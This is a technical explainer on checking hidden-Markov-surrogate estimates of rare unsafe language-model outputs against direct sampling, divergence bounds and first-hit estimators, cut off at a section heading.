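# Validating surrogate probability estimates for language model events too rare to sample

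## What is being checked, and why can direct sampling not check it?

A language model generates text by drawing one small piece at a time from a probability distribution. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on another. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know how often the dangerous outcome occurs, but when it is rare enough, counting it in test runs stops working. An alternative is to fit a simpler probability model, called a tractable surrogate, to the language model's output and compute the probability of the dangerous outcome under the surrogate. This computation always returns a number, but it is hard to find out whether that number is also correct for the language model.

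Researchers have built tractable surrogates mainly to steer generation, for example to force a text to contain certain words. No published study appears to have tested one directly on very rare unsafe outputs. The closest evidence comes from other methods of estimating the probabilities of rare language model events, so applying it to surrogates is an inference.

### The event and its probability

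Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The tokens added after the prompt are called a continuation. The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before that token.

An event has a definite probability only once the decoding settings are fixed, because they control how each token is drawn. The best-known setting is temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the vocabulary, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens, which can reduce a tiny probability to exactly zero.

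A judge decides which continuations count as unsafe. It may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Write $J(x,y)=1$ when the judge marks continuation $y$ of prompt $x$ as unsafe, and let $E$ be the set of all such continuations. For continuations of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, the language model probability of the event is

$$P(E)=\sum_{y\in V^{L}:\,J(x,y)=1} p(y\mid x).$$

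*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines the harmfulness of a prompt by this same sum. Each term is easy to compute, but there are far too many of them, because there are $|V|^L$ possible continuations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at about $10^{47}$ for ten-token continuations from GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For 50-token continuations, it is about $10^{235}$.

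Working backwards from the end of the text does not help, because it requires a separate value for each partial text, and the number of partial texts grows as fast as the number of complete ones. Each value is the chance of an unsafe ending from that partial text, calculated as a weighted average of the chances after each possible next token. Discarding unlikely branches can miss a very rare event. In their experiments, Kapoor and colleagues follow at most two next tokens at each of eight steps. Even if those two tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step, the resulting tree is only guaranteed to cover $0.99^8$, or about 92%, of the total probability. An event with a probability of one in a hundred million could lie entirely in the remaining 8%.

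### How a hidden Markov surrogate computes an event probability

The usual tractable surrogate for text is a hidden Markov model. At each position, the model is in one of $H$ hidden states, which are numbered labels with no preset meaning. Three tables fully define the model: the probabilities of starting in each state, of moving between states, and of emitting each token from each state (*TRACE Back from the Future*, 2025). Given the current state, the token does not depend on earlier tokens (*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026).

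Researchers fit the tables by distillation, which means drawing many texts from the language model and adjusting the entries until the surrogate gives those texts a high probability on average. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) distills surrogates from 32-token texts generated by GPT-2 Large. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) also uses a distilled hidden Markov model as its surrogate.

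The states are what make the sum over continuations manageable. A small invented example shows how. Let $E$ be the event that one particular token appears somewhere in a three-token continuation. The surrogate has two states, A and B, and starts in A. At each step it moves from A to B with probability 0.01, and from B back to A with probability 0.1. It never emits the token in A, and in B it emits the token with probability 0.001. Write $h_t(z)$ for the probability that the token appears at position $t$ or later, given that the surrogate is in state $z$ at position $t$. Then, starting from the last position:

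- $h_3(A)=0$ and $h_3(B)=0.001$
- $h_2(A)=0.99\times 0+0.01\times 0.001=0.00001$
- $h_2(B)=0.001+0.999\times(0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0)\approx 0.0019$
- $h_1(A)=0.99\times 0.00001+0.01\times 0.0019\approx 0.000029$

So $S(E)$, the surrogate's probability of the event, is about $2.9\times10^{-5}$. These few lines account for all of the roughly 127 trillion three-token continuations possible with GPT-2's vocabulary. The calculation is this short because different texts that reach the same state have the same probabilities for what comes next under the surrogate, so they can be merged. Texts can't be merged this way for a language model, because those probabilities are different after each different beginning.

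The same backward pass works for more complex events. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) gave a version for combinations of keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to any event that a deterministic finite automaton can recognise. Such an automaton reads the tokens one by one, changes state according to a fixed table, and accepts or rejects the text at the end. The recurrence runs over pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state. Generating $n$ tokens under such a constraint takes time proportional to $nmH^2$, where $m$ is the number of edges in the automaton, so the time grows linearly with $n$ rather than exponentially.

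Yidou-Weng and colleagues list some events whose probability a surrogate of this kind can compute exactly: the text ends within a given number of tokens, it contains a keyword, or a sufficiently simple classifier labels it toxic. For events defined by nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible moves on the same token, *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) offers an approximation that, with a chosen high probability, lies within a factor $1\pm\varepsilon$ of the hidden Markov model's exact probability. A judge that is itself a large neural network generally fits none of these forms. Anyone who wants an exact $S(E)$ for "the judge finds this harmful" will probably have to substitute a simpler event.

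"Exact" here means that the arithmetic on the three tables contains no approximation. An answer can be exact even if the tables don't resemble the language model where it matters. In the invented example, changing the emission probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the answer about tenfold, and the new answer is just as exact as the old one.

A surrogate's probabilities may not match the language model's. In a hidden Markov model, the prompt can affect the rest of the text only through the current hidden state, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information passed this way cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states, which is 10 bits for 1,024 states. They also give an example using a standard hidden Markov model fitted to GPT-2 Large. When a phrase describes someone being fired "after just one", the next word should be much more likely to be "season" if that person is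 a coach rather than an employee, but the model's prediction barely changes. They address this by using the language model's internal representation of the prompt to set the starting probabilities of the hidden states. This improves the fit, but summing over continuations still gives the surrogate's probability, which may still differ from the language model's.

### Randomness over prompts and randomness over outputs

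Studies of rare language model events measure two different quantities under similar names. One is $P(E)$ as defined above, where the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from sampling tokens. Yang and colleagues study this case, as do Kapoor and colleagues when they assess a single prompt.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, do the reverse. They run their models at temperature 0, so each prompt has exactly one output, and draw the prompts at random from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish words. They estimate the probability that the model's next token after a random prompt is a chosen target. For any single prompt, the probability of this event is either 0 or 1.

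This difference matters in practice. Suppose an unsafe output has an overall probability of one in a hundred million across all prompts and draws. Every prompt might carry that same tiny risk, or one prompt in a hundred million might trigger the output every time, in which case a user who finds that prompt can repeat the harm at will. A surrogate for continuations of a given prompt addresses the randomness over outputs. Results such as Wu and Hilton's bear on it only by analogy, because they show how an estimator behaves on small probabilities in a problem where the randomness has a different source.

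### What 100,000 samples can show

In a hypothetical example, a language model continues one fixed prompt for 50 tokens under fixed decoding settings, and a judge marks each continuation safe or unsafe. A hidden Markov surrogate, fitted to the model, estimates the probability of an unsafe continuation as $S(E)=10^{-8}$, or one in a hundred million. To check this estimate, a tester draws 100,000 continuations from the language model itself, and the judge marks all of them safe.

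Each draw misses the event with probability $1-P(E)$, so $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-P(E))^n$. When they all miss, the 95% upper bound on $P(E)$ is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is almost exactly $3/n$ for large $n$. Here the bound is $3\times10^{-5}$, about 3,000 times the surrogate's estimate.

The weakness of the test is easier to see from the chance of drawing an empty sample under different true values:

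| True $P(E)$ | Compared with $S(E)=10^{-8}$ | Chance of no hit in 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | 100 times smaller | 99.999% |
| $10^{-8}$ | equal | 99.9% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 times larger | 90.5% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1,000 times larger | 36.8% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 3,000 times larger | 5.0% |

The tester should expect to see no occurrences of the event in the sample whether the surrogate's estimate is right, a hundred times too low, or a hundred times too high. More generally, Wu and Hilton note that once the probability is well below $1/n$, the average over $n$ samples is almost always zero, so the tester cannot use it to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

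A hit would be more informative. If $S(E)$ were correct, 100,000 draws would have about a 0.1% chance of containing any unsafe continuations, so finding one would be a good reason to distrust the surrogate. With some luck, sampling on this budget can therefore show that the estimate is far too low, but it cannot show that the estimate is too high or confirm that it is correct.

More samples do help, at a steep price. The number of hits in $n$ draws has mean $nP(E)$ and a standard deviation close to the square root of that mean. Dividing one by the other gives the relative standard error of the estimate, about

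$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nP(E)}}.$$

A relative error of 10% thus requires about 100 hits. At a probability of $10^{-8}$ that takes $10^{10}$ continuations, and at $10^{-9}$ it takes $10^{11}$, the figure Yang and colleagues cite. They estimate that even a much looser standard, with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, typically requires about 92 million draws for a group of events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token continuations.

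In their timings, one 50-token continuation from GPT-2 Small took 0.023 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the tester's 100,000 draws take less than 40 minutes, and $10^{10}$ draws take more than seven years. Models in current use are far larger than GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and the judge also has to read every output. Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws by sampling from a distribution where the event is more common and reweighting the results, but it requires having such a distribution first.

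### Why the difference matters at scale

A failure with a probability of one in a hundred million is negligible in a single conversation, but Yang and colleagues point out that with a billion people running automated systems at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times. In the running example, a billion draws from the prompt would produce about 10 unsafe continuations if the surrogate is right, and about 30,000 if the true probability is at the upper bound that the tester's sample allows. A company might accept 10 but refuse to deploy if it expected 30,000. No single prompt is likely to be run a billion times, so a real forecast would have to average over the prompts that people send. Wu and Hilton add that the mix of prompts can change after training, for example through deliberate attack, and that behaviour too rare to appear in training may then become common.

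### Three sources of error

Surrogate mismatch and sampling error can each make a surrogate's figure disagree with another estimate. Surrogate mismatch is the difference between $S(E)$ and $P(E)$ for the same event, and validation is meant to measure it. Sampling error is the chance variation in the estimate of $P(E)$ that $S(E)$ is compared with. Computing $S(E)$ exactly adds no sampling error, but chance variation in the samples used to fit the surrogate affects its tables, and any resulting error in $S(E)$ counts as part of the mismatch.

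Judge error is the difference between the outputs that the judge flags as harmful and those that really are. When harm is rare, this error can be much larger than the probability of harm itself. Suppose truly harmful continuations have a probability of $10^{-8}$, and the judge flags all of them but also flags one harmless continuation in a million. The probability that the judge flags a continuation is then about $10^{-6}$, and about 99% of that probability comes from harmless ones. A surrogate could match it perfectly and still overestimate the probability of harm by a factor of a hundred. A rule such as "this token appears" has no judge error, because the rule defines the event. Kapoor and colleagues, who use language models as judges, warn that their probabilities hold only for the particular judges they used.

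In one of their experiments, they took 540 prompts for each of four models and compared the harmful probability in their truncated tree with the share of harmful outputs among 100 fresh continuations. The rank correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. The two measures could disagree because the tree left out part of the distribution, because they relied on different judges, and because 100 draws give a noisy share. The correlation alone does not show how much each of these contributed to the disagreement, even though the events were common enough to appear in 100 draws.

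## Why does a good average fit say little about a rare event?

Researchers fit a tractable surrogate to typical text and usually test it on typical text too. An event with a probability of one in a hundred million has almost no effect on the fit or the test. A surrogate can therefore match the language model closely on average and still misestimate the event's probability by a factor of a thousand or more.

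### How researchers fit and test surrogates

To distill a surrogate, researchers maximise the average log probability it gives to the language model's texts. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* did this for a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states, using 200,000 fresh 32-token texts in each of 40 rounds. *TRACE Back from the Future* used 10 million texts. Generating them took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, and the fitting took two hours.

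Yidou-Weng and colleagues use a hybrid surrogate, in which GPT-2 Large's representation of the prefix (the text so far) sets the starting probabilities of a hidden Markov model. Only a single linear layer connects the two models. GPT-2's parameters stay frozen, and the hidden Markov model uses the same tables for every prefix. The team generated 10 million 32-token texts for fitting and another 10,000 for testing. They cut each text at a random point and measured how well the surrogate predicted the second part from the first.

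Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that guesses uniformly among $k$ tokens has a perplexity of $k$. The hybrid's perplexity was roughly 10–15% below that of a standard hidden Markov model, and 60% below it for the first token after the prefix. A second baseline, trained with a method by Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, did no better than the standard model.

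The team also used the surrogates to steer GPT-2. On a task that requires a sentence containing given keywords, both surrogates satisfied the requirement every time, and the hybrid raised a score for overlap with human-written sentences from 0.290 to 0.321. On a toxicity test, 25.4% of prompts led unsteered GPT-2 to produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. Steering with the standard surrogate reduced this to 1.6%, and the hybrid reduced it to 1.5%. (The paper variously labels these figures as average and maximum toxicity, but they match the definition in *TRACE*.)

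None of these tests compares $S(E)$ with $P(E)$ for a rare event. An event with a probability of $10^{-8}$ has only a 0.01% chance of appearing in the 10,000 test texts, and about a 10% chance of appearing in the 10 million fitting texts.

A surrogate can steer a language model well even when its probabilities are wrong. At each step, the method multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by the surrogate's probability that the finished text will meet the requirement, then rescales the results to sum to one. If all the surrogate's probabilities were a thousand times too small, the rescaling would cancel the error. *TRACE* distorts the probabilities on purpose. Before training its toxicity classifier, it pushes the target scores towards 0 or 1, so that a text with a 20% chance of being non-toxic counts as having about a 0.002% chance. A further distortion during generation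 improved control, cutting the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 2.6% to 1.6%.

### What the Kullback-Leibler divergence hides

Write $P(y)$ and $S(y)$ for the probabilities of a single continuation $y$ under the language model and the surrogate. The standard measure of average fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,S)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{S(y)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the language model to the surrogate is the average log ratio of the language model's probability to the surrogate's, measured in nats over texts drawn from the language model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* notes that maximising the surrogate's average log probability on the language model's own texts minimises this divergence.

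*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the divergence normally can't be estimated, because the source's true probabilities are unknown. It can be estimated when the source is itself a model with accessible log probabilities, as a surrogate's source often is. Perplexities also help, because the difference between two surrogates' log perplexities on the same test texts estimates the difference between their divergences per token. A 10–15% reduction in perplexity is about 0.11 to 0.16 nats per token. Since a divergence can't be negative, the divergence between GPT-2 Large and the standard hidden Markov model must have been at least about that large.

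An error on a rare event is tiny on this scale. If the language model and the surrogate give the event probabilities $P(E)$ and $S(E)$, their divergence must be at least

$$P(E)\ln\frac{P(E)}{S(E)}+(1-P(E))\ln\frac{1-P(E)}{1-S(E)}.$$

The divergence equals this minimum when the surrogate gives $E$ the wrong total probability but gets the relative probabilities right among the texts inside $E$ and among those outside it. Suppose $P(E)=10^{-5}$ and $S(E)=10^{-8}$. The first term is about $6.9\times10^{-5}$ and the second about $-1.0\times10^{-5}$, so the event alone can add as little as about $6\times10^{-5}$ nats per continuation, or $1.2\times10^{-6}$ per token over 50 tokens. The improvement that Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured is around a hundred thousand times larger. A table of perplexities would therefore not reveal that the surrogate's estimate is a thousand times too low.

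The faulty surrogate even gets a better average score than the language model itself when the test set contains no unsafe texts. It gives too little probability to $E$, which leaves slightly more for everything else, so every text outside $E$ is a little more likely under the surrogate than under the language model.

Making the error far worse adds little to the divergence, because the logarithm grows slowly. If $S(E)$ were $10^{-100}$ instead of $10^{-8}$, the error would still add only about 0.002 nats. Overestimates add even less. If the original figures were reversed, so that the surrogate's estimate was a thousand times too high, the error would add about $10^{-5}$ nats.

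The same reasoning shows how much error a given divergence allows. A general result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the absolute error for any event to

$$|P(E)-S(E)|\le\sqrt{D/2}.$$

A total divergence of 0.01 nats would be an excellent fit, but it still allows an absolute error of about 0.07. When $S(E)=10^{-8}$, the exact expression above gives a tighter limit, but $P(E)$ could still be just under one in a thousand, almost 100,000 times the surrogate's estimate. The surrogates tested so far fit much less closely. At 0.1 nats per token, the divergence over 50 tokens would be 5 nats, and the true probability could then be about 0.3 when the surrogate's estimate is $10^{-8}$.

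### Evidence that errors gather in the tail

These calculations show errors that are possible despite a good average fit, but not whether fitted models make them. The available evidence on that comes from neural models, not hidden Markov surrogates.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2-medium model on 1.5 million sentences and treated it as the true source, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then fitted other models to a million sentences drawn from this source and compared their probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 new sentences. On average, the fitted models gave the new sentences too little probability. Some shortfall was inevitable, because the average log ratio of true to fitted probability over texts from the source is the divergence, which is positive unless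 the two models match exactly. But the shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced it, and then the gains levelled off.

The fitted models had assigned the missing probability to malformed text. They overestimated the probability of sentences that the team had altered by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens up to 30 times.

The fitted models were transformers and LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and some had the same architecture as the source. A hidden Markov model is less flexible, so it would probably do no better. But LeBrun and colleagues measured the probabilities of single sentences, while the probability of an unsafe event is a sum over many texts, so errors may partly cancel. If the pattern still holds, a surrogate would underestimate an event made up of fluent but unusual text and overestimate one that includes a lot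 of garbled text. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would not correct both errors.

Chen and colleagues study the tail through what they call the coverage profile. In the present notation, this is the probability that a text drawn from the language model is at least $N$ times less likely under the surrogate:

$$C_N=P\left(\frac{P(y)}{S(y)}\ge N\right).$$

The divergence $D$ is the average of the log ratio, while the coverage profile $C_N$ describes its whole distribution. They prove that $C_N\le D/\ln(N/e)$ whenever $N\ge e$, and that this bound cannot be improved for some pairs of models. With a divergence of 0.01 nats and $N=1{,}000$, up to 0.17% of the language model's output could be texts whose probability the surrogate underestimates by a factor of 1,000 or more. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence improved steadily during training while coverage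 sometimes got worse. The version with the best average fit may therefore have worse coverage than another version.

They also show that under maximum-likelihood fitting, coverage can improve faster than the divergence does, so a large divergence doesn't prove that the tail is bad. But their main theorem assumes that the family of models being fitted contains the true source, and a hidden Markov model with a few thousand states almost certainly can't reproduce GPT-2. Coverage would also have to be extremely good, with $C_N$ below about $10^{-5}$, to rule out by itself a thousandfold underestimate of an event with $P(E)=10^{-5}$.

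### Two bounds that would help

A useful guarantee has to limit how far the surrogate's probabilities fall below the language model's on the unsafe texts themselves. The simplest assumes that $P(y)\le M\,S(y)$ for every text $y$ in $E$. Adding up both sides over $E$ gives

$$P(E)\le M\,S(E).$$

If the language model's probability for every text in the event $E$ is at most $M=100$ times the surrogate's, a surrogate estimate of $10^{-8}$ for $E$ guarantees a true probability of at most $10^{-6}$. But errors on individual tokens multiply, so even small ones can break this limit. If the language model's probability for each token is 1.1 times the surrogate's, the ratio after 50 tokens is about 117. If it is 1.5 times the surrogate's, the ratio is over 600 million.

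The second guarantee uses an average instead of the worst case. The chi-square divergence is

$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{(P(y)-S(y))^2}{S(y)}=\sum_y\frac{P(y)^2}{S(y)}-1,$$

so $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $P(y)/S(y)$ over texts drawn from the language model. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$P(E)=\sum_{y\in E}\frac{P(y)}{\sqrt{S(y)}}\sqrt{S(y)}\le\sqrt{\sum_{y\in E}\frac{P(y)^2}{S(y)}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{y\in E}S(y)}\le\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,S(E)}.$$

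If $S(E)=10^{-8}$ and $1+\chi^2=100$, the bound $P(E)\le\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)S(E)}$ guarantees only that $P(E)\le10^{-3}$. Even for a perfect surrogate, with $\chi^2=0$, it gives $10^{-4}$. A refined bound, $|P(E)-S(E)|\le\sqrt{\chi^2S(E)}$, gives zero error for a perfect surrogate, but it guarantees that $P(E)$ is at most twice $S(E)=10^{-8}$ only if $\chi^2$ for the entire distribution is at most $10^{-8}$.

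A tester can't determine $M$ or $\chi^2$ from ordinary samples. A tester with access to the language model's token probabilities can compute $P(y)/S(y)$ for any text, but the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the largest ratio overall. The average ratio in a sample can also be too low. Suppose $P(E)=10^{-5}$ and $S(E)=10^{-12}$, and the surrogate is otherwise accurate. Then $1+\chi^2$ is about 101, and $E$ accounts for 100 of that. In a sample with no unsafe texts, the average ratio would be 0.99999, which looks like a perfect fit.

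The coverage profile gives a weaker guarantee that a tester can check. Texts in $E$ with a ratio below $N$ have a total probability of at most $N\,S(E)$, and all texts with higher ratios together have probability $C_N$, so

$$P(E)\le N\,S(E)+C_N.$$

If no text in a sample of $n$ has a ratio of $N$ or more, the 95% upper bound on $C_N$ is about $3/n$. In the earlier example of 100,000 draws and $S(E)=10^{-8}$, choosing $N=1{,}000$ limits the event's probability to $10^{-5}+3\times10^{-5}=4\times10^{-5}$. Finding no unsafe texts in the same draws gives a tighter limit of $3\times10^{-5}$. The ratio check needs no judge and covers every event at once, but for a single event it can't improve on direct sampling.

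### Where the number comes from when the data contain no instance

If the fitting data contain no unsafe text, its observed frequency is zero, so any positive estimate from the surrogate has to come from smoothing or from the surrogate's structure. Chen and colleagues give the simplest case, a variable that is either 0 or 1. If the data contain only zeros, the maximum-likelihood probability of a 1 is exactly zero, and the divergence from the true distribution is infinite.

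Smoothing means reserving some probability for things that the data don't contain. One simple way is to add a small constant $\alpha$ to every count. In an invented example, each hidden state accounts for 78,000 tokens of the fitting data, which is about the average for 4,096 states and 10 million 32-token texts. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a token that never appears in the data then has a probability of

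$$\frac{\alpha}{78{,}000+50{,}257\,\alpha}$$

in every state. This is about $1.3\times10^{-7}$ for $\alpha=0.01$ and about $1.3\times10^{-9}$ for $\alpha=0.0001$. The choice changes the estimate a hundredfold, but it would raise perplexity by less than 1%.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues instead pass each row of their tables through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one, so no entry can be exactly zero. How close an unused entry gets to zero depends on its starting value, the learning rate and the length of training. They trained each model on at least 100 million continuation tokens, a stopping rule unrelated to rare events.

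An unsafe text may also consist entirely of common tokens in a combination that the data don't contain. The surrogate's structure then determines the estimate. In a hidden Markov model with only one state, tokens are independent. If two tokens each have a frequency of $10^{-5}$, the model gives the pair a probability of $10^{-10}$ at any given position. The language model's probability for the pair might be $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-15}$. Ten million 32-token texts contain 310 million adjacent pairs, but would probably not include this one in either case. With more states, the surrogate can learn some of the dependence between tokens, but it still assumes that the current state captures everything relevant about the earlier text.

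Every estimation method relies on assumptions. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove that no estimator can learn the missing mass, the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample, to within an arbitrarily small relative error for every possible distribution. Their proof constructs pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though their missing masses are in a ratio of 7 to 5.

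The classic Good-Turing estimator estimates the total probability of unseen outcomes as the share of draws whose outcome appeared exactly once. It works when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that its probabilities fall off slowly, but it fails for geometric distributions, in which each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. It would also be of little use for long continuations. Almost every 50-token text in a sample is likely to be unique, so the estimate would be close to 1 and would not show how much of the unseen text is unsafe.

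Mossel and Ohannessian show that if a distribution is known to be geometric, estimating its single parameter from the data is enough to recover the probability of the unseen outcomes. A hidden Markov surrogate also infers the probability of rare outcomes from common ones. If the language model were a hidden Markov model of the same size, enough ordinary text could in principle determine $P(E)$ without a single unsafe example. Since it isn't, the accuracy of $S(E)$ depends on how closely the surrogate's assumptions hold for unsafe texts, which we can't check using data that contain none.

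## Which rare events have probabilities that can be known independently?

To measure a surrogate's error on a rare event, a tester needs a reference probability, which is a value of $P(E)$ that doesn't come from the surrogate and whose own error is known. Getting one is impractical for most rare events. For a few kinds of event, though, a tester can get one from the language model's token probabilities with little computation, even when $P(E)$ is one in a billion.

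### Events fixed by the opening of the text

The easiest case is a particular text, whose probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The first few factors alone give the probability that a continuation begins with a given phrase. If each token in a four-token phrase has a probability of 0.01 given everything before it, the probability that the model opens with that phrase is $10^{-8}$, with no sampling error. A hidden Markov surrogate can compute its own probability for the same phrase just as quickly, so the two are easy to compare.

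But the comparison follows only one path, while an unsafe event can usually happen at many positions and after many different beginnings. Even moving the phrase to the end of the text causes this problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that ends in the word "love". Computing the exact probability of that ending requires summing over every possible text that has it. For events like this, a tester has to estimate the reference probability from samples.

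### Counting hits in billions of samples

Wu and Hilton obtained their reference probabilities by brute force. They paired each of three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, with eight artificial distributions of prompts. For each of the 24 pairs, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and recorded which token it produced. A token's reference probability is the share of prompts that produced it.

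For each pair, they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a share between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. For hexadecimal prompts, the two- and four-layer models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used all of them. This gave 5,926 reference values. The estimation methods under test could use only $2^{16}$ runs each (about 65,000), too few for direct sampling to work on these targets.

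The reference probabilities are noisier for rarer events. In $2^{32}$ samples, an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ has an expected count of about 4.3, so the relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{4.3}$, or about 48%. At $10^{-8}$ the expected count is 43 and the error is 15%, and at $10^{-5}$ the error is about 0.5%.

Selecting tokens by their observed share biases the reference values upward, because rare tokens tend to be included when they happen to be sampled more often than expected and excluded when they are sampled less often. A token needs at least five hits for its share to exceed $10^{-9}$. A token with a true probability of $5\times10^{-10}$ has about a 7% chance of getting that many, and its reference is then more than twice the true value. Requiring at least 50 hits would limit the relative standard error to about 14% but raise the smallest usable reference to about $1.2\times10^{-8}$.

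How much this matters depends on the size of the error the tester wants to detect. Five hits give a 95% confidence interval from about $3.8\times10^{-10}$ to $2.7\times10^{-9}$. That is precise enough to reveal an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but not to distinguish a correct estimate from one that is double the true value.

Brute-force sampling was feasible because the models were tiny and each sample required predicting only one token. At the speed that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Small, generating $2^{32}$ continuations of 50 tokens would take about three years on one graphics processor. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work in Wu and Hilton's setting and say that direct sampling can't feasibly provide such reference probabilities in a realistic deployment.

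### The first-hit identity

Yang and colleagues found a way to get reference probabilities for one family of events with much less computation. In these events, a chosen token appears anywhere in the continuation. At each step, their method keeps the probabilities of the tokens that the model doesn't draw, which direct sampling discards.

Let $v$ be the target token, $y_\ell$ the token at position $\ell$, and $y_{<\ell}$ the continuation before that position. Every continuation that contains $v$ has exactly one first occurrence of it, so $P(E)$ is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that $v$ first occurs there. For a first occurrence at position $\ell$, two things must happen: the earlier text must not contain $v$, and the model must then draw $v$. Once the earlier text is known, the chance of that draw is simply the next-token probability $p(v\mid x,y_{<\ell})$. Averaging over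 the earlier texts and adding up the positions gives

$$P(E)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p(v\mid x,y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v\notin y_{<\ell}\}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over ordinary continuations from the language model, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The tester generates a continuation in the usual way and adds up the target token's probability at each step, stopping once the token has appeared. The average of these sums over many continuations estimates $P(E)$ without bias.

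The sum has to stop when the token first appears. For example, if there are two positions and the token has a probability of 0.5 at each, it appears at least once with probability 0.75. Half of the continuations draw it at the first position and have a sum of 0.5. The other half continue to the second position and have a sum of 1. The average is 0.75, which matches the probability. Adding both probabilities every time would give 1, which is the expected number of occurrences.

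At $10^{-9}$ the gain is enormous. Suppose that a continuation has 50 tokens, and the target token normally has a probability of $10^{-11}$ at each position. The sum is then $5\times10^{-10}$. Suppose also that one continuation in ten reaches a context that suits the token better, which adds another $5\times10^{-9}$ at a single position, for a sum of $5.5\times10^{-9}$. The average is

$$0.9\times(5\times10^{-10})+0.1\times(5.5\times10^{-9})=10^{-9}.$$

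The standard deviation of the sums is $1.5\times10^{-9}$, or 1.5 times their average. The relative standard error with $n$ continuations is therefore $1.5/\sqrt n$, so 22,500 continuations reduce it to 1%. The target token will almost certainly not appear in any of them. Direct sampling would need $10^{13}$ continuations for the same precision.

The method works this well only if suitable contexts are common enough to appear in the sample, because the identity removes the need to draw the rare token but not the need to sample the text leading up to it. If the token instead depended on a context that occurs once in ten million continuations, and had a probability of 0.01 there, the event would still have a probability of $10^{-9}$. But a million continuations would probably miss that context, and both the estimate and its calculated error would be far too small.

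It also would not have helped Wu and Hilton. At temperature 0, the target's next-token probability is always 0 or 1, so adding up probabilities gives the same result as counting hits.

### Other events that split up the same way

Several other questions about tokens have the same structure. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) focuses on where a symbol first appears, because more complex queries often break down into questions of this kind. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) also considers whether one symbol appears before another. A tester could adapt the first-hit sum to that event by adding the first symbol's probability at each step until either symbol appears. For a text that ends in "love", the tester would use only the probability at the last position.

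*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh et al., 2026) generalizes the first-hit sum. The method assigns a number, called a potential, to every partial text. At each step, it replaces the change in potential caused by the sampled token with the average change over all possible next tokens. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed potential, but its variance depends on which potential is chosen. The first-hit sum is the case where the potential is 1 for partial texts that contain the target token and 0 for all others.

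The best possible potential is the probability that the event will happen given the text so far. Using it would remove sampling error, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. Re and colleagues therefore use approximations, whose benefit varies greatly between events. For the expected number of times a short phrase appears, the median reduction in variance was about 99% after adjusting for the computation used, equivalent to taking roughly a hundred times as many samples. For the probability that a detector identifies a text as watermarked, it was 36%, equivalent to about 1.6 times as many. In a third experiment, potentials learned from data reduced the variance of an importance-sampling estimator by a median of 12%. Reductions of 12% or 36% are useful, but they wouldn't make it practical to estimate the probability of an event at $10^{-9}$.

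A tractable surrogate could supply the potential, since it computes the probability of an event from any partial text. The estimate of the language model's probability would still be unbiased, but if the sample missed the texts on which the surrogate is wrong, the estimate would stay close to $S(E)$ and appear to confirm it. A reference used to test the surrogate should therefore not take its potential from the surrogate.

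### The Iterative Unalignment events and their references

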